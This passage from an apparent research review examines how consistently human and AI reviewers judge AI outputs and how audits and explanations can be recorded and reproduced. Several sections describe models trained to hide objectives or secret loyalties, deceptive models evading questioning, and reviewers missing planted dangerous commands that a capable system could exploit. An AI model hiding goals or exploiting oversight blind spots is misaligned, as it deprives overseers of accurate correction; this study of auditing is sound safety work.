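Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed or complies with the rules. The 0.67 threshold comes from Krippendorff. The other two are Caban's own, and there is little evidence for those exact numbers. Caban argues that a team that can't reach the threshold should conclude that it hasn't specified clearly enough what it is measuring, rather than lower the threshold.

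### People agree more about actions than about explanations

People can agree well about what an agent did. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labeled 2,264 actions by computer-using agents as on task or as one of three kinds of off-task action, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals labeled 198 outputs from phone-operating agents as safe, unsafe or failed, with a 95% confidence interval for kappa of 0.69 to 0.85. Annotators in *AURA-Eval* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.742 on agents' thoughts and actions, which would pass Caban's threshold for safety scoring but not for deployment. The researchers dropped eight ambiguous samples, four of them because more than one label was defensible, so the alpha is probably slightly too high for everyday oversight, which includes such cases.

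Judgments of quality are less consistent than judgments of risk. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators who scored the same agent episodes from 0 to 3 gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% for its helpfulness. Almost a third of the pairs of helpfulness scores differed by at least two points.

People also disagree when they diagnose failures. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people examined 536 failures of multi-agent systems. All three blamed the same step in 74% of cases, but their agreement on the kind of failure was only moderate (kappa = 0.574). The study closest to the work of Ana's team is *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), in which three experts sorted 60 comments by AI code reviewers into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. If Ana thinks a warning points to a real bug and Ben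 thinks it's noise, a better display of the warning may not help them agree.

Agreement seems to be lowest when people rate explanations. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), seven experts rated an AI's explanations of how it controlled systems such as greenhouses. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. The low agreement on accuracy is surprising, since technical accuracy should be less a matter of taste than clarity. It may be because not everyone on the panel of four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists could judge accuracy. The experts agreed more about which explanations were better than about how good each one was, so a team might get more consistent results by asking reviewers to compare two explanations instead of scoring each one.

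Adding more dimensions to a rating form may not help much. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), about 24 people rated each explanation on five dimensions. Individual raters agreed little with each other, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variation across the five dimensions, so the ratings largely reflected one overall impression.

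Written standards appear to work best when reviewers can look up the answer. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts classified sources using standards written by other people. On new sources, their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for whether a state controlled it. When experts in *NewsBench* (2026) checked whether factual claims were supported, alpha was only 0.39.

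### Two studies of mental health chatbots

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They had a rubric that described each score in detail, and they practiced using it together for 90 minutes. Agreement was still poor, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.087 and 0.295 depending on the factor.

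The lowest figure was for boundaries, or how clearly the chatbot acknowledges its limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 92% of the responses, including 96% of those that Expert A gave a 4. In an interview afterward, Expert C said they gave high scores only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

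Disagreement was also large on some of the most dangerous topics. Scores differed by an average of 0.598 points on responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst categories, but their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602.

Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to the experts' different clinical philosophies. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, and Expert C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would resolve this, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view.

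The interviews explain the scores on boundaries well, but they are weaker evidence about the other factors. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't rule out that much of the remaining disagreement came from raters' own inconsistency. The paper also describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it's hard to tell whether C saw more or less danger in the responses than the others did.

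Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement on a related task. Six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk, and three clinicians judged each conversation. They used a rubric called VERA-MH, which has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. The clinicians rated each dimension as "best practice", "suboptimal" (flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone), "high potential for harm", or "not relevant" (the user shows no sign of risk).

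The clinicians made these ratings with a 30-item form. Each item described a specific behavior, and the worst behavior determined the rating. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings.

In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a language model applies a later version of the rubric. It answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each dimension. If it finds a failure, it assigns the rating and skips the rest of that dimension. The chatbot gets "best practice" only if the model has answered every question and found nothing wrong.

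The rubric settles the question that divided Experts A and C. If a chatbot doesn't disclose that it is an AI or remind the user of this, that counts as suboptimal with low potential for harm. A and C could both apply this rule consistently, even if neither thought it was right.

But when a judgment is split into small items, two people who read one item differently can end up with ratings at opposite ends of the scale. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5% of the 229 disagreements between pairs.

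### Why the two studies don't settle the matter

The studies differ in nearly every respect, so we can't conclude from them that a detailed form raises agreement from about 0.2 to almost 0.8.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, who each rated everything | Six clinicians, three per conversation |
| Material | 360 single responses | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
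| Judgment | A score from 1 to 5 on eight factors | One of four ratings on five dimensions, using 30 items |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, plus feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Main statistic | ICC for each factor | Alpha for all dimensions together |
| Result | 0.087 to 0.295 | 0.77 |

The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap, because Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha for all their factors together, and it was only 0.147. The material might explain some of it, since a long conversation gives a clinician more information than a single reply. Bentley's clinicians also used all four ratings fairly often, which suggests that the conversations included clear successes and failures. Reliability is lower when the items hardly differ, and when a rater gives almost everything a 2, there is little variation for raters to agree on.

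All six of Bentley's raters worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and training may have inflated agreement. The raters might therefore have agreed fairly well about suicide risk without the form. Jafari's psychiatrists were chosen for their different specialties and approaches, which probably lowered their agreement.

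Belli and colleagues write that the question-by-question structure made clinicians more consistent with one another. That is plausible, but the clinicians in Bentley's study always used the form, so the study had no comparison group. A clean test would give clinicians from several employers the same conversations and the same amount of training, and randomly assign half to use the 30-item form and half to give general scores.

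### Is disagreement an error or information?

Bentley and colleagues treat the remaining disagreement as a sign that their rubric needs clearer definitions, while Jafari and colleagues treat disagreement as information that is lost when scores are averaged. If one overseer gives a chatbot a 4 for boundaries and another gives it a 2, the average of 3 suggests a mediocre performance, though neither of them rated it that way.

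Others have defended the second view more generally. *PluriHarms* (2026) argues that people's judgments about AI harm depend on their values and culture, and that averaging their disagreements risks building AI around a narrow set of values. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about technical work. When several AI agents fail at a joint task, experts may blame different steps because the failure is hard to diagnose, and a single official answer would hide that difficulty.

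The company still has to approve or reject the change that lets a fired employee keep reading its files for an hour, but it can keep the separate judgments on record and decide by a common rule. Similarly, Jafari and colleagues recommend sending the items with the most disagreement to further human review.

The right response also depends on the source of the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous instructions, and differences in values. If Ben judges the agent's summary when he should be judging its code, he needs training. If the rubric says that access must end "promptly" and Ana thinks an hour is prompt, the rubric should state a time limit. But if they both understand the effect and Ana thinks faster pages are worth the delay, somebody with authority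 has to choose. Oesterling and colleagues add that clarifying an ambiguous rule often means making a choice about values too, as the VERA-MH rule on AI reminders does.

They also developed a way to find the source without asking people to explain themselves, since people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Software checks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple model for each annotator that shows which concepts lead that person to label a text unsafe. The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with more than 80% accuracy. A company with enough past reviews could use a similar method to learn that Ben reacts to access rules and Ana doesn't, but it would still have to decide which of them to follow.

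### Strictness, particular cases and bad days

In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the inconsistency of professional judgments into components, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies to cancer treatment. *Level noise* is a difference in general strictness, as when Ana rejects 10% of the agent's changes and Ben rejects 30%. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people react to particular cases. Ana and Ben might both reject 20% of changes, but Ana mostly rejects slow code and Ben mostly rejects loose access rules. The two combine as

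system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In this scheme, pattern noise includes *occasion noise*, a person's own inconsistency from day to day. Chloe might approve a change on Friday afternoon that she would have rejected on Monday morning.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for these components in 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise.

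The 81.8% share is too high because their model has no separate term for the individual case. The figure therefore also includes real differences in quality between answers, on which physicians often agreed. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed implies that noise makes up about 60% of the variation. Even so, strictness accounts for only about 4% of that noise.

Strictness mattered far more on the boundaries factor in Jafari's study, where A's and C's average scores were 1.7 points apart. One likely reason is that the HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to a specific criterion, which leaves less room for personal ideas about what a 3 means. This is a guess, because the tasks were otherwise very different, but it fits the expectation that a shared rubric is best at replacing each reviewer's private standard with a common one.

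A rubric can reduce pattern noise if reviewers react differently because nobody told them how to weigh something. In *Repair or Resample?*, agreement was lowest (a kappa of 0.374) for the category covering agents that repeat themselves or stop making progress, so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. But they calculated agreement from the first round of labels, so the study doesn't show whether the rule worked.

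Giving all reviewers the same facts might reduce disagreement more than rewriting the criteria. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the medical science was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%. Reviewers may make different assumptions when information is missing, while experts who know the science is unsettled can still agree on what a good answer looks like. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better information would not remove most of it.

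Some pattern noise is worth keeping. Chloe may reject a change because it resembles a failure she saw in a previous job. If she has to ignore anything that isn't on the rubric, overseers will agree more often, but the team will catch fewer errors.

Rubrics probably help least with occasion noise. A checklist can stop a tired reviewer from skipping a question, but she may still read the code carelessly. The only direct way to measure this noise is to show people the same items again after they have forgotten them, which neither the HealthBench project nor Jafari's team did. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If overseers are anywhere near that inconsistent, some apparent differences between Ana and Ben come from Ana's own judgments varying from day to day,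 and a tool personalized to those differences would be fitted to noise.

### Reviewers can agree and all be wrong

Suppose the company's rubric covers only whether the tests pass and whether the agent gave a reason for every edited file. Ana, Ben and Chloe will then agree perfectly and approve the change that stores permissions for an hour, even though it lets the fired employee keep access.

Automatic graders can fail in the same way. Caban gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

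Reviewers can agree closely and still miss most errors. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If about one dangerous command in seven had been obvious to everyone and the rest had fooled everyone, the testers would have had a kappa of 1 with about the same catch rate. Measures of agreement can't detect errors that all reviewers share, and a capable system might learn to exploit those errors.

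Language models that act as judges can also be consistent but wrong. Bentley and colleagues had four models rate the same 90 conversations five times each. Each model's repeated ratings agreed closely, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98, but the models flagged only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm.

Explanations may make false agreement more likely. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations, correct or not, increase users' satisfaction. If so, several reviewers may approve of an explanation mainly because they were given one.

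A clearer rubric can also raise agreement without improving the judgments. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with language models as judges on three sets of texts. Clarifying the rubric made the models agree more with each other on one set, but did not detectably increase their agreement with human experts. On all three sets, the models matched the experts slightly less well with the clarified rubric than with a control rubric that contained random clauses, although the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. People may respond differently, but a team that rewrites its rubric should check whether its reviewers catch more errors as well as whether they agree more.

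Rechecking some verdicts on which everyone agrees can uncover shared mistakes. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether an AI system should allow a request, refuse it, send it for review or warn the user. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. The researchers sent the 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 items on which the annotators agreed with each other but not with a separate AI model. This method misses any mistake that the model shares with the annotators. Planted errors are a better check because the team already knows the right answer.

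## Can a second person check an explanation made for the first?

Planted errors can test reviewers in advance, but after a real failure someone has to judge an old review. Suppose Ana approves the change that stores permissions for an hour, and six months later a fired employee uses that hour to copy customer files. An outside auditor wants to know whether Ana's review was sound. If all reviewers get the same explanation, the auditor can read what Ana read. If the agent wrote one for Ana alone, or explained the change in a conversation with her, the auditor can read only what someone saved.

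### Repeating an audit and reproducing it

An auditor *repeats* an audit when she runs it again herself with the same tool. A different auditor *reproduces* it if she reaches the same findings. Repeating an audit shows how much of the result was luck, but it can't expose a fixed habit or a blind spot in the tool. If Ana's display always leaves out the one-hour delay, she may approve the change every time.

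Even repeating a result is difficult with AI systems because their behavior varies from run to run. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI institutes ran together, including one in which two AI agents made repeated attempts at 79 hacking puzzles. One agent solved 45 of them on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other agent did the same on 39. Two auditors who each ran one of these puzzles once could honestly report opposite results for the same agent. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so an auditor should report a success rate over several runs.

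AI systems that conduct audits vary too. According to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), detailed guidance brought one AI auditor closer to human reference judgments, but the auditor's conclusions still changed between runs. Audits can also be wrong. The organizers of one reproduction project withdrew a finding against a paper after discovering that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. Such mistakes are much easier to find when the auditor's steps are on file.

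### What the second auditor needs

To reproduce Ana's review, the auditor needs four things:

- *The model version.* The company may have updated the coding agent several times since the review, and today's version may explain the change differently.
- *The inputs.* These include the task Ana's team gave the agent, the code as it stood that day and the files the agent read.
- *The tool settings.* These include the instructions behind the explanation, the degree of randomness and any length limit. A personalized tool also has a profile of Ana, which may change every time she uses it, so the company has to save a copy as of that day.
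- *The explanation as shown.* The auditor needs the exact text and images on Ana's screen, and needs to know which details she would have had to click to see.

Small differences in settings can change test results a lot. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a test in which American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school math problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. By sharing their code and output logs and reading the transcripts together, the three teams traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and how long it let the model reason, which they could not have learned from the scores alone. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

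On a reading test, the same institutes deliberately wrote different instructions, and the model's scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. None of the institutes made an error. The American team had put more work into its instructions, so its score measured how the model performed with more help.

Hardware settings seem to matter less. In the main analysis of *Same Model, Different People* (2026), purely numerical settings changed none of 228 verdicts. A less precise number format did move one measured gap between men and women from 0.04999 to just over the study's limit of 0.05, but only when the researchers weighted the survey data. Changes in how the researchers deployed the models altered six pass-or-fail verdicts, though none under the one criterion that comes from regulation. Hardware settings are worth saving because they take up almost no space, but an auditor who disagrees sharply with Ana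 should look first at the instructions.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that keeps this kind of record automatically. It saves its own version, the model, the randomness settings and a *hash* of every prompt and response, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. By default, the tool stores the hashes but not the text, to limit how much data it holds. For Ana's auditor, the company also has to keep the full explanation, because a hash can confirm that a document is the one Ana saw but can't be used to recover it. Running the model again may not recover it either, because the same settings do not guarantee the same output.

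Better records may also help auditors agree. In *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning results, and two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, then looked for invalid work among the runs whose numbers matched the published ones. When the stronger agent worked from the papers' original code, Codex rejected 51 of 838 runs and Claude rejected 4. When it worked from improved records, neither rejected any of 962. With a weaker agent, the auditors still disagreed on some runs made from the improved records, with Codex rejecting 23 of 968 and Claude 6. Part of the gain may have come from the agents doing better work, which would leave the auditors less to disagree about.

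### The experienced-auditor test

Financial auditors have long had to document their work for readers who took no part in it. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, requires in *AS 1215* that records let "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The records must also show that reader who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An amended version of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026. The background to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* links the experienced-auditor test to an older standard for government audits.

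Several other parts of the rule would suit AI oversight. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion and document disagreements within the team. They have 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the file, and must keep it for at least seven years. After those 14 days, nobody may delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds to it must record their name, the date and the reason. If the file does not show that the auditors carried out a step, an oral explanation alone cannot prove that they did, though it can clarify other written evidence.

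Under a rule like this, the file would have to show what the agent told Ana about the change, what she checked and why she approved it. The auditor would not accept her word that the agent had given her a convincing explanation.

The test is less strict than a reproducible audit because the outsider must be able to follow the work but doesn't have to agree with it. The auditor might understand every step of Ana's review and still conclude that she was wrong. Formats can therefore be personalized, as long as a stranger can follow them. But an explanation can fail the test because it is tailored to what its reader already knows. If Ana's version mentions only "the usual session store," she knows what that implies for a fired employee, but the auditor may not. So a short personal version needs a link to a fuller one.

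In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard for audits of leading AI companies. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions, except where the first auditor used techniques of her own. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. If Ana had to do this, she couldn't relax her acceptance test after reading a persuasive explanation.

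Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected, because rigid procedures can become box-ticking. They would standardize the criteria, the stages of an audit and the records, but leave much of the investigation to the auditor. This division seems sensible, though it is a proposal and not a result. Even with excellent records, two auditors using different methods may reach different conclusions.

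### Explanations that take the form of a conversation

Explanations are hardest to record when they depend on the reader's replies. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make the most developed proposal for this kind of explanation in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model talks with a person over many turns, infers what she knows and where she is confused, and uses this to teach her how the model works. Kim and colleagues contrast this with *inspective* methods, in which researchers examine the model's internal parts.

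The agent might notice from Ben's questions that he doesn't know how the service looks up permissions. It could explain that first, then describe the change, then ask him when a fired employee would lose access. If Ben answers that access ends immediately, the agent can correct the misunderstanding, which a fixed page of text couldn't detect.

Kim and colleagues have larger aims than code review. Earlier researchers extracted chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a language-model version that finds out what a player already understands and sets puzzles just beyond that level. They argue people will need such teaching to keep up with systems that know things no human knows. They suggest measuring its success with a prediction test on new cases.

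But they concede that the method is poorly suited to some high-stakes work. It relies on the model's cooperation, and a conversation may never reach the behavior that matters. They think inspective methods may be better for potentially deceptive models, for example in an audit for hidden goals. As a partial remedy, they propose questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, so that a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers can see. They have not tested this in an experiment. An honest model can also mislead, because models often have little insight into why they behave as they do.

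Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that reproducibility is very hard to achieve. The person's answers determine what the model explains next, so two auditors cannot have the same conversation. Even experts who attended the same school and work on the same project will probably prefer different explanations, and small changes in an expert's wording can produce quite different replies from the model.

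### Can a summary stand in for the conversation?

Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to inspect. If a tool highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, everyone can look at the same picture and argue about it. But the main product of Ben's conversation with the agent is his own understanding. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can end by writing a summary report, like meeting notes, which people can help improve.

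This works fairly well for the purpose they describe, letting people check their understanding and align expectations. It works less well for an audit because, in their proposal, the system under review writes the summary of how it explained itself. Ben can correct a mistake if he notices it, but if the agent has left him with a false belief, a summary that repeats the belief will look right to him.

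The summary may also omit the most revealing parts of the conversation. Suppose Ben asks whether the change affects people who lose access, the agent answers with a paragraph about page speed, and Ben moves on. A summary could accurately record that they discussed side effects and performance, but the transcript would show an auditor that Ben asked the right question and never got an answer. The financial rule about contradictory information exists for similar reasons, since people who write up a conclusion tend to leave out what didn't fit.

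Another model could write the summary, but it might miss the same things as the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study in which the verdicts of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A second model is still worth having, but the company shouldn't treat it as fully independent.

A better remedy is to tie each claim in the summary to evidence outside the conversation. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI systems reanalyze published research under a rule that every number in the final report must come from an audited script, not just the AI's own statement. Similarly, if the coding agent writes in its summary that permissions refresh every hour, it should cite the line of code that sets the interval. The auditor can then check the claim without trusting the agent or reconstructing Ben's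 side of the conversation.

Links to evidence help reviewers catch false claims but not omissions. To deal with omissions, the company could require the agent to answer a few fixed questions for every reviewer, such as who can see what after the change and for how long. The company should also keep the full transcripts. Nobody has time to read them all, but an auditor could compare a random sample with their summaries. If she checked 50 and found no serious omissions, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all the summaries had one.

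Claims about the agent's reasons would remain hard to check, because the code shows what the change does but not why the agent chose it. If the agent gives Ana and Ben different reasons, the auditor can see the inconsistency, but may need to examine the model's internals to learn whether either reason is true.

### Explanation methods disagree about the same prediction

The objection to conversations depends on older methods giving everyone the same explanation to inspect, which they do only if everyone uses the same method. Many of these methods perform *feature attribution*, which scores each input by its contribution to a prediction. For a rejected loan application, one method might put most of the weight on income and another on existing debt.

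Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, though they acknowledge an earlier study that had measured disagreement between several methods. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work; 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree.

To measure the problem, they compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of each method's top *k* features that also appear in the other's:

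feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

If two methods each list five reasons for rejecting a loan and three of the reasons are the same, their feature agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a reason only if it has the same position on both lists.

For a program that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, two methods that scored whole regions had a feature agreement of 0.95, while two others that scored single pixels produced rankings with almost no correlation (0.001). An auditor who switched methods could therefore see nearly the same explanation or a very different one.

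Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 who had encountered the problem, seven used personal rules, such as choosing a favorite method, and five described no way to resolve it. Only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful to the model. The sample is small, but it suggests that tools can become personal without anyone deciding that they should. Ana and Ben may each settle on a method out of habit, possibly without their company ever finding out.

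### Different methods can answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. One of their examples is a model with a single input *x* and the output

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

The output rises steeply at first and then levels off, reaching about 0.99 at *x* = 1. A simple gradient method measures how much the output would change if *x* increased slightly from there. The curve is nearly flat at that point, so the result is about 0.03. Integrated Gradients measures how much the output changed as *x* went from 0 to 1, and gives 0.99. Both calculations are correct, even though *x* hardly matters by the first measure and accounts for the whole output by the second.

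An explanation also depends on the value an input is compared with. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) simulated data in which one input had an average of 2 and added its own value to the outcome. When this input is 2, its contribution is 2 if the method compares it with zero, but 0 if the method compares it with the average. Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and less because some explanations are better than others.

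Sarpong and Commey recommend that an auditor make a few checks before declaring that two explanations really disagree. She should confirm that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. She should then compare the methods' starting points and how they treat a missing feature, and check how much of the difference comes from approximation. If none of this explains the difference, she should report it as a real disagreement. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for publishing an explanation covers much the same information, along with random seeds and known weaknesses.

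This argument suggests that the methods are more reliable, but it also counts against letting overseers choose freely among them. If Ana's tool measures small changes and Ben's measures total contribution, Ana and Ben are learning different things about the same system and may not realize it. A company could let them choose between a chart and a sentence, but it should decide which quantity both tools must show. That decision is harder for a coding agent, because attribution for large language models is still largely an open problem, according to Sarpong and Commey.

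### Separating the tool from the reviewer

Suppose Ana uses tool A and accepts 80% of the agent's changes, while Ben uses tool B and accepts 60%. The 20-point gap could come from the tools, the reviewers, or both. More data of the same kind won't separate these causes, because the reviewer and the tool always change together.

The company can find out by having each of them also use the other's tool:

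| | Tool A | Tool B | Effect of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Ben | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Effect of person | 5 points | 5 points | |

Both reviewers' acceptance rates are 15 points higher with tool A, and Ana's is 5 points higher than Ben's with either tool. So the tools account for 15 points of the original gap and the reviewers for 5, which means that training Ben to be more like Ana would have addressed the smaller cause.

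A reviewer's first judgment of a change would influence the second, so the company has to use different but comparable changes for this. It could randomly assign the changes to four batches, one for each combination of reviewer and tool. With 100 changes per batch, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points on both effects. The company could be confident that the tools differ, but the 5-point difference between Ana and Ben might be due to chance.

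The tool's effect may depend on the person. If Ben accepted 60% with either tool, tool A would raise Ana's acceptance rate by 15 points and leave Ben's unchanged. This pattern could justify personal tools, but it is harder to detect. To estimate the difference between the tool's effects on Ana and Ben with a 9-point margin, the company would need about 400 changes per batch, or 1,600 reviews in total.

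Even a precise result would not show which tool is better, because tool A might raise acceptance by hiding flaws. To find out, the company would have to plant errors in all four batches.

If a tool learns from its user, it may begin adapting to Ben when he borrows it from Ana, so that after a week he is no longer using the tool she used. The company therefore needs to be able to freeze Ana's profile and load it for someone else, including the outside auditor, who needs to see the change as Ana's tool would have presented it. A company buying a personalized tool should ask for this feature before signing the contract, since it may be difficult to add later.

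### When several auditors examine one model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise with several teams. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, using methods that included searching the training data, probing the model's behavior and examining its internals. This is encouraging because it shows that auditors can reach the same finding by different routes. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find the objective. Limited access is the obvious explanation, but the fourth team also consisted of different people, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of the people, just as a comparison of Ana using tool A with Ben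 using tool B cannot separate the tool from the person.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI investigator different sets of tools to examine 56 models they had built. The models had hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, that they would not admit to when asked directly. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Success also depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the model to hide its behavior. An audit that finds nothing therefore means little unless the report names the tools the auditor used.

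Auditors who see the same record still need to agree on what counts as a failure. In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, annotators disagreed about whether a sequence of agent actions was harmful. One open question was whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Agents also sometimes began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification. Human annotators counted this as a failure, but some AI judges counted it as a pass. Seah and colleagues recommend deciding how to judge such cases before the test.

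Agreement between auditors is also weaker evidence when they share a tool. *Who Audits Whom* cites an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone. AI auditors built on one model have even more in common. If Ben rechecks Ana's review with her tool, he tests her judgment but may miss whatever the tool leaves out. If he uses another tool, he can catch some of those omissions, but if his conclusion differs from hers, it is harder to tell why. For an important change, the company could ask Ben to use Ana's tool and Chloe to use a different one.

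Few organizations can learn much from such comparisons yet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were only concepts or proposals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a future oversight body could have a separate auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. It could also publish how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Those figures would show whether better records are enough to make AI audits reproducible, or whether auditors also need to use the same methods.

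## What do law and accountability require?

Even a perfect record of Ana's review doesn't settle whom the review has to satisfy. Being accountable for a decision means owing reasons for it to somebody else, who can question them and act if they are inadequate. The agent's explanation helps Ana decide, but the customer whose files the fired employee copied never saw it and doesn't share Ana's knowledge of the code.

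Outsiders will ask the company for different things. The customer will want to know what happened to her files. A court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and a regulator may care less about this change than about how the company reviews thousands of changes. An explanation that helped Ana reach the right answer in ten seconds could be useless to any of them.

Ana can read a shorter version than a court would, as long as both versions rest on the same reasons. If Ana approved the change because the agent assured her that the usual safeguards covered fired employees, the company can't later tell the customer that she weighed faster pages against the risk.

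### This reader or a reasonable reader?

A company can use an *individual test* or a *reasonable-reader test* to judge whether an explanation is clear enough. An explanation passes the first if this particular overseer understood it, and the second if a competent person in her position, taking ordinary care, would understand it. Law often relies on imagined people like the reasonable reader. For example, the PCAOB's rules refer to an experienced auditor, and European consumer law often relies on how an average consumer would read a label.

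The tests can give opposite results. An explanation that only mentions the usual session store passes the individual test for Ana, who knows what that implies, but fails the reasonable-reader test because a competent newcomer would not know this. If Chloe's version states the delay in its first line, but she misunderstands it because the phone rings while she is reading, it passes the reasonable-reader test and fails the individual one.

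The main argument for the individual test is that real people catch errors. If Chloe misreads the text, she misses the flaw, even if the text was clear. The company can also check Chloe's understanding with a prediction test. A reasonable reader is hypothetical and can't be tested, so someone has to decide what that reader would know, and a senior engineer may well imagine a reader much like himself.

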